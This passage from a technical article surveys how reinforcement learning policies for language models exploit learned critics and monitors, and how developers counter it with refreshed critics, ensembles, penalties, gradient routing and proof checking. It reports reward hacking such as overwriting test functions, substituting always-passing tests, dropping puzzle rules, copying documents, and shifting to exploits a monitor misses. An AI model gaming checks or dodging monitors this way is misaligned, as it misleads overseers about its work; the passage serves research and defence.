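Their remedy for the audit is likewise to test the critic on failed traces that don't meet its condition. These may be hard to find in current output. If 98% of failed traces meet the condition, a developer has to label about 5,000 failures to find 100 that don't. Keeping old failures for both testing and retraining is easier.

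The experiments used small critics, and none refreshed a language model or trained a policy against the refreshed critic. The audit problem also disappears if the developer has trusted labels for the single condition and tests the critic against them. But the advice to keep old failures fits the evidence from settlement, where Reddy and Karmakar's ten-round loop added new results to the critic's original data instead of replacing that data.

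### Labels that repeat the critic's mistakes

With enough labels, a retrained critic learns to accept each kind of trace about as often as the labeller does. In the earlier example of a hundred filtering rounds, retraining on even the most recent traces would not stop the decline if the labeller also accepted plausible errors more often than correct traces.

When the policy supplies its own labels, there may be no outside source of correction. A common method treats the policy's most frequent answer to a question as the right one. If six of ten traces for the cookie problem end in 3 and four end in 6, the wrong answer, 3, earns the reward, and more traces will end in 3 after training. The policy can get a perfect score by giving the same answer every time.

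*Co-rewarding* (2025) tested three self-rewarding methods on two sets of mathematics problems, and all three collapsed on both. Two of them, one rewarding majority agreement and the other the policy's own certainty, quickly reached the highest rewards in the comparison. Training with an answer key raised the reward more slowly and steadily.

The paper's own methods make the labels depend less on the policy being trained. One method uses answers to a reworded version of a question to label the original, and answers to the original to label the reworded version. Training on both versions without exchanging labels did not work as well, so extra data doesn't explain all of the benefit. The other method takes its labels from a source separate from the policy being trained, and it stayed stable on both problem sets. Neither method uses known correct answers, so an error can still earn a reward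 if it also occurs on the reworded question or if the separate source makes it too.

Zhou found the same weakness in self-play experiments where one model both wrote and judged the answers. Updating the critic along with the policy does not remove this weakness unless the critic's labels contain outside information.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, get that information from reference answers. Their critic reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's trace. At every training step the policy learns from the critic's scores, and the critic then learns from a pair of traces:

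1. A rule-based checker finds a trace from the policy whose answer matches the reference.
2. A second language model rewrites that trace so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer doesn't match.
3. The critic learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of right answers. Cooper therefore uses the checker to choose good examples and the critic to score answers in unusual formats.

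Hong and colleagues report that updating the critic prevented the reward hacking they saw with a frozen one. Final accuracy improved only slightly, by 0.54% on average for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The wrong examples used to train the critic are edited versions of correct traces, which may be a limitation. If the policy learns its own way of making wrong answers look right, this procedure never trains the critic on those answers with the label "wrong".

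### A critic trained as an opponent

An adversarial critic trains on the policy's own mistakes. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a method called RARO that needs only questions with expert answers. The critic is given a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, and either tries to pick the expert's or declares a tie. It earns a reward for picking the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's. Both get a partial reward for a tie. If a tie earns the critic 0.55, it should pick an answer only when that pick is more than 55% likely to be right.

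One language model acts as both policy and critic, as in Zhou's self-play, but here the labels are based on which answer came from the expert. This is always known, so the critic cannot earn a reward just by approving of the policy's work.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Countdown puzzles and on DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems. The table compares its accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers and reinforcement learning from an exact check.

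| Task and policy size | Fine-tuning | Adversarial critic | Exact check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

On DeepMath, the critic can use the expert's answer as an answer key, so its job is easier than that of a critic that sees only the policy's solution. Poetry is closer to the tasks the method is meant for. The largest policy's poems beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning. GPT-5 judged the comparisons, so this result depends on another learned critic.

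The critic also scores how closely an answer resembles an expert's rather than whether it is correct. A policy could earn a high reward by copying experts' habits or mistakes, and once the critic can't distinguish the policy's answers from the experts', the reward provides no signal for further improvement.

The method depends on several stabilising measures. When the critic judged single answers instead of pairs, DeepMath accuracy for the smallest policy fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. Cai and colleagues explain that as the policy approaches expert level, a critic that sees only one answer can only guess, which makes the reward very noisy. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%.

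Removing the store of past answers caused the biggest drop, to 35.4% accuracy, which is no better than fine-tuning. The critic normally trains on both new answers and old ones from throughout the run, so that it doesn't forget mistakes the policy no longer makes.

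## Keeping the score tied to correctness

Refreshing a critic requires a steady supply of true labels or expert answers. A developer without that supply can still stop training early, use more critics or penalise known exploits. On some tasks, an exact check can replace the learned critic.

### Choosing when to stop

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy close to its starting point, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments they had much the same effect. Both add little compute, but they limit only how much the policy changes, and it can learn some bad behaviors with only a small change.

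In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied documents, with a reward for sentences that the documents support. Without a KL penalty, the reward reached 98.9 out of 100, while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact matches with the true answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. With a KL penalty, copying from the documents stayed at its original level, but answers still became shorter and less informative, and the model refused more questions. The model probably wrote some vague answers and refusals before this training, so making them more common would have increased the KL penalty only slightly.

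A developer with true labels can choose when to stop training by testing saved checkpoints on held-out traces. The sample has to be fairly large. If accuracy is around 60%, a five-point fall between two checkpoints equals two standard errors only with about 770 independent traces per checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint also brings back the optimizer's curse. Among 20 equally good checkpoints, each tested on its own 400 traces, the highest measured accuracy overstates that checkpoint's true accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, so the final accuracy figure should come from fresh traces.

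Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence despite a fivefold difference in size. This suggests that a developer without labels for the task could find the peak on a small policy, or on similar problems that do have labels, and stop the real run at the same KL divergence. But the peak moves with the difficulty of the problem. In the rare-exploit example, best-of-N peaks at 1.8 nats when 30% of traces are correct and at 3.4 nats when 5% are. Using the lower limit on the harder problem gives 55% accuracy instead of 91%, while using the higher limit on the easier problem gives 93% instead of 98%.

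Developers can also detect the problem from changes in the policy's behaviour, if they know what to count. In the access-rule experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the number of cited features distinguished the padding policies from all the others within the first third of training. A developer who included padded explanations in an audit before training would at least learn to count citations.

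A monitor used in training may stop working as an alarm. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors that read a policy's internal representations. With two such monitors, lowering the reward of suspicious traces kept hacking near zero in all three runs. When the researchers instead added a penalty directly to the training loss, the two best versions kept hacking low for roughly 300 steps, after which one failed in one of three runs and the other in all three. By step 720, none of the monitors used for the direct penalty flagged known hacks at its original threshold, even in runs where the policy rarely hacked. Perhaps the direct penalty let training alter the representations that the monitors read.

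### Several critics instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models. The first takes the mean and the second takes the minimum. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer sets λ. The table applies each method to two invented traces, with λ = 1.

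| Trace | Three critics' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.70, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 1.00, 0.98, 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The mean ranks the wrong trace higher because two inflated scores outweigh the one low score. The minimum rejects it, and does so whenever at least one critic doesn't overrate the trace. The third rule's result depends on λ, and with λ = 0.1 the wrong trace would also win, by 0.713 to 0.700.

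Taking the minimum makes an ensemble pessimistic. If three critics are unbiased and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is 0.85 too low on average, the reverse of the optimizer's curse. This would do no harm if every trace's score were lowered equally, but critics probably disagree more about unfamiliar methods, so the minimum may penalize a correct solution simply because it is unusual.

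Running several critics also multiplies the memory and compute needed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by having the critics share one language model, with a separate final linear layer for each. It then uses the lowest of their scores. Five separate critics with 7 billion parameters each would need 35 billion parameters, while each extra linear layer adds only a few thousand. But critics that share a model use the same features, so they are likely to share any mistake that comes from those features.

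Shared mistakes limit any ensemble. Suppose *k* critics have errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error, as a fraction of a single critic's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*.

If the correlation between critics' errors is ρ = 1/3, averaging three critics leaves 56% of a single critic's error variance, averaging ten leaves 40%, and no number leaves less than 33%. This value of ρ is plausible, since Zhou found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between critics' verdicts on wrong answers. Training worsens the problem because the errors that critics share are the ones that most increase the reward of a policy trained on the whole ensemble. That may be why ensembles have reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

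Judges share some biases more widely than others. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five language-model judges from four companies. All five had a style bias, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, ranging in size from 0.10 to 0.76. Three judges also preferred longer answers, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A panel of these judges could cancel some of the preference for length, but most of them would probably still give higher scores to a policy that learned to format its wrong answers nicely.

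Choosing judges from a different model family may matter less than expected. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted errors by altering the source passages that a model answered from, then asked judges to compare the answers with the original passages. It compared matching and non-matching judges on the same answers and found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss such errors in their own model's work. These judges had a reliable text to check against, which Zhou's critics lacked. But Zhou's results point the same way, since after self-play Gemma accepted slightly more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen did.

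The voting rule also matters, and a good rule for monitoring can be a bad one for training. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve teachers and students. At first, only 0.6% of the evaluators' flags were correct. The company then softened the rubrics, chose a judge model for each evaluator, and flagged an output only when repeated runs of a judge all failed it. After these changes, 49% of flags were correct, and the evaluators still caught every failure in a test set of egregious ones.

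Under that rule, an answer passes if at least one run passes it. If each of five independent runs overlooks a subtle error 10% of the time, the panel overlooks it 41% of the time. That may be acceptable when the goal is to save analysts' time, but a policy trained on the panel's verdict would learn to exploit those misses.

Another option is to keep some critics out of training and use them only to measure the result. Earlier experiments give mixed evidence that this works. Mahmoud and colleagues' outside judges detected that medical answers had become less accurate, but mainly when they judged without the rubrics used in training. Zhou's panel accepted more wrong answers after self-play, although two of its three members took no part in the self-play. Liu and colleagues' policies misled a stronger judge that had not trained them. A separate panel is therefore most useful if it judges by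 different criteria from the training critic. It must also stay out of training, because Zhou's policy learned to satisfy the panel once the panel's verdict became its reward.

### Penalties for known exploits

Once someone has noticed an exploit, a developer can try to penalise it, which works well if a monitor can recognise the exploit reliably. *Steering RL Training* tested such penalties with Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose setup let a policy overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without countermeasures, the trained policy passed by cheating on about 79% of evaluation problems. With a perfect monitor, penalising flagged traces cut the cheating rate to about zero, and the policy programmed slightly better than one trained without the loophole.

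Screening, which leaves flagged traces out of the update, was a little less effective. The policy still cheated 0.9% of the time, and the rate was slowly rising. Some correct solutions also overwrote the tests. The monitor's definition of cheating didn't cover these solutions, so they stayed in training and kept reinforcing overwriting tests.

Penalties from a monitor artificially degraded to 90% accuracy left an average cheating rate of 15%, because the policy found the loophole in one of the three runs. A probe that was only 80% accurate during training brought the rate to zero. As with critics, the monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict its effect. Inaccurate penalties also hurt the policy's programming more than inaccurate screening did, probably because they punished code that involved no cheating.

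Penalizing one exploit can make another worse. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies to answer questions from retrieved documents, using simple word-based measures of what a critic without an answer key checks for. The experiment tested a format penalty and a cleaning step as countermeasures, alone and together, over six matched seeds. The format penalty led to a verbatim copying rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for cleaning alone.

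On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the policies from the main training setup averaged 21% accuracy, against 51% for the untrained model. This counts only answers that the policy stated itself. A critic that checks for support in the documents would still rate the copied text as highly faithful. When a policy stated its answer before copying, the answer was still usable, but unnecessary text followed it. Nagori also found that a standard faithfulness metric returned no score for 28–41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained model's answers. A rise in unscored answers might therefore be a useful warning that requires no labels.

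*Copying Is Not Grounding* explains why such rewards favour copying. Let ρ now be the share of sentences copied from the documents, *s*_c the share of copied sentences that the checker finds supported, and *s*_a the same for sentences the policy wrote itself. The reward is

R = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a).

If *s*_c is 98% and *s*_a is 80%, raising the copied share from 30% to 60% lifts the reward from 85.4% to 90.8% without improving any sentence the policy writes. When the researchers penalised copying, the copied share fell to 11.8%. The reward was still 92.0 out of 100, even though the policy declined 64.5% of questions and much of what remained was empty.

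One approach is to keep adding penalties during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring responses from recent training steps. It looks for serious flaws that appear only in the high-scoring responses and aren't already penalised, then describes each flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single response. It is instructed to propose no penalties rather than penalise something good. This can catch new exploits as the policy develops them, provided the language model recognises them. It won't help if a wrong answer looks correct to both the language model and the critic.

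### Confining what flagged traces teach

Penalising what a monitor flags can leave the policy free to misbehave in ways that the monitor doesn't flag. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, try to avoid this by leaving the reward alone and using the monitor to decide which parameters a trace may change. They adapt gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced as a way to confine a capability to a chosen part of a network. Their version is called GRAFT, for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning:

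1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons throughout it, named RETAIN and FORGET.
2. The policy writes traces with both sets switched on, and the monitor flags some of them.
3. Unflagged traces update both sets. Flagged traces update only FORGET, at double strength.
4. Between these updates, the policy practises on separate "anchor" tasks that don't allow the exploit, with only RETAIN switched on.
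5. After training, the developer deletes FORGET.

A flagged trace keeps its full reward, so the policy gains nothing by hiding an exploit from the monitor. But GRAFT excludes flagged traces from the group average it uses as a baseline. Suppose four traces earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the monitor flags the first. The baseline is the average of the other three, 1/3. After dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.5, the advantages of those three are +1.33, −0.67 and −0.67. These add up to zero, so the comparison among the traces RETAIN learns from is balanced.

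The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a programming version of the Countdown puzzle. The policy had to return both a solution and a test to check it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected every case where the policy substituted an always-passing test, but no cases of the other two cheats.

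With a penalty on flagged traces, the policy stopped using the first trick entirely and instead removed the rule in about 26% of traces. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the policy used the first trick in up to 38% of traces while FORGET was in place, and deleting FORGET brought all kinds of cheating close to zero. On a version of the puzzle that makes cheating impossible, the policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Adding and deleting the extra neurons without routing left a cheating rate of about 22%, so the routing itself helped reduce cheating.

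Ward and colleagues found a similar pattern in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the policy earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed" when answering questions about colours, and the monitor recognised every rewarded word except "indeed". Under a penalty, the policy learned to write "indeed" consistently. GRAFT avoided this shift and reduced cheating more than any other method they tested.

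They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on traces from software agents, half of which contained cheating. The monitor had labelled only a fifth of the cheating traces. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction, however. Without the prompt, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

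It isn't fully clear why deleting FORGET also removes exploits the monitor never saw. In the Countdown test, the policy could already get full reward with the first trick, so training did little to push it toward the others. That can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the traces were fixed in advance. FORGET may already contain whatever makes cheating likely, leaving less for RETAIN to learn from an undetected case, but Ward and colleagues have little evidence for this.

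The method has drawbacks. FORGET can absorb useful skills, which are lost when the developer deletes it, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty did. If the policy starts cheating in every trace, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Anchor tasks without exploits may also be hard to find, and in the toy tasks, training without anchors reduced performance to near zero in two of six cases.

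Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, that they tested only small models and simple monitors. They chose tasks where penalties were known to fail. A learned critic's mistakes could be harder to remove, because a persuasive wrong solution may have little in common with the wrong solutions that a monitor flags. If so, deleting FORGET would not remove the persuasive ones.

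A monitor may not be necessary, but none of the replacements tested in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* was precise enough. The replacements were directions in the model's internal activations, computed from 20 pairs of solutions, one cheating and one clean. Directions computed from gradients carried the most information.

### Checking the critic's reasons

When a critic explains its verdict, a developer can check the explanation too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of check to train a critic for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, where there is no final answer to match.

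Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The critic learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so a critic that gave 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 still earned 0.5.

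This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the critic can earn full reward by giving 0 and inventing a fault that isn't there. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second critic, the meta-verifier:

1. Experts graded the first critic's analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score.
2. The meta-verifier learned to predict those grades.
3. The researchers trained the first critic again, multiplying its old reward by the meta-verifier's grade. A correct score with an invented reason now earned little or nothing.

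The average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. However, the quality figures came from the meta-verifier, whose grades the critic had just trained on, so some of the rise could be over-optimisation.

The policy learned from the critic too. It wrote a proof followed by its own assessment of the proof, and its reward was

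0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score.

The assessment score was high if the policy predicted the critic's score and gave valid reasons. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the policy assessed it accurately, but it earned nothing if the policy rated it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1.

As the policy improved, the researchers needed labels for harder proofs. They had the critic analyse each proof several times and the meta-verifier vote on every fault it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld by the vote, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof was labelled correct. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

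The meta-verifier removes false alarms by reviewing reported faults, but it can't catch a fault that no analysis reports. The only defence against missed faults is to run more analyses. If each analysis finds a subtle flaw 10% of the time and the analyses are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.1%. If each finds it only 1% of the time, the chance is 53%. If the critic can't detect the flaw at all, more analyses won't help, and the next critic will learn to score the flawed proof as correct.

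The contest results suggest that such blind spots were not disastrous. Shao and colleagues' system started with 64 proofs per problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against a top human score of 90. These results are good evidence that real correctness improved, because the experts took no part in the training. But they are for the whole system, so they don't show how much meta-verification added.

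*R-Align* (2026) applies a similar idea to critics that choose the better of two responses. A second model compares the critic's reasons with a reference explanation, picks out the facts that decide the case and checks whether the critic mentioned them. A critic that chooses correctly for an irrelevant reason therefore fails. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for some of the test data after seeing the right choices, so critics could be judged against a fluent but mistaken explanation.

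### Replacing the critic with a proof checker

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour and finds that verdicts generally become less credible as they take fewer resources to produce, come earlier and come more often. A formal rule can give a strong guarantee, but only if it describes the task properly. For example, one rule in the survey requires a robot's gripper to close within 0.25 metres of a table. A program can check this exactly, but a gripper that closes on empty air at the right height also passes.

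Proof assistants have the same limit. Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what its author meant. If a policy formalizes the misreading in Trace E of the cookie problem as 4 × 12 ÷ 16 = 3, Lean will accept a proof of that claim because it is true, even though 3 isn't the answer to Beth's problem.

When problems are hard, a small share of flawed formal statements can account for most of the accepted proofs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are much easier than intended, and a policy proves them all. If it also proves 40% of the other 950, it produces 430 accepted proofs, and 12% of them are for flawed statements. If the other problems are so hard that it proves only 2% of them, it produces 69 accepted proofs, and 72% are for flawed statements. A policy that writes its own statements during training could make this worse by learning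 to write easy ones.

Developers can protect such a gate by having people check the statements and a computer check the proofs. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, reviewers examine each proposed problem before it enters the benchmark, and a program then verifies the submitted solutions. A reviewer has to read only a short statement, even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages. The method still requires mathematics that Lean can express without much extra work, and problems submitted to the leaderboard should need at most about a page of new definitions.

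AI systems increasingly produce the formal proofs themselves. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of how an internal model found new results on ten problems. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Using the same model for the argument and the formal proof doesn't weaken the proof check, because Lean verifies the proof independently of the model. Someone still has to read the translated statement to confirm that it matches the original.

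Mathematics written by AI can still contain errors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

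The withdrawals test formal checking only if the three manuscripts had formal proofs, which is not clear. If they had none, the case is consistent with the view that Lean catches slips of this kind, since a wrong sign in a proof step would normally stop the proof from compiling. If they had complete formal proofs of their main claims, the mistake was more likely in how someone had stated those claims.
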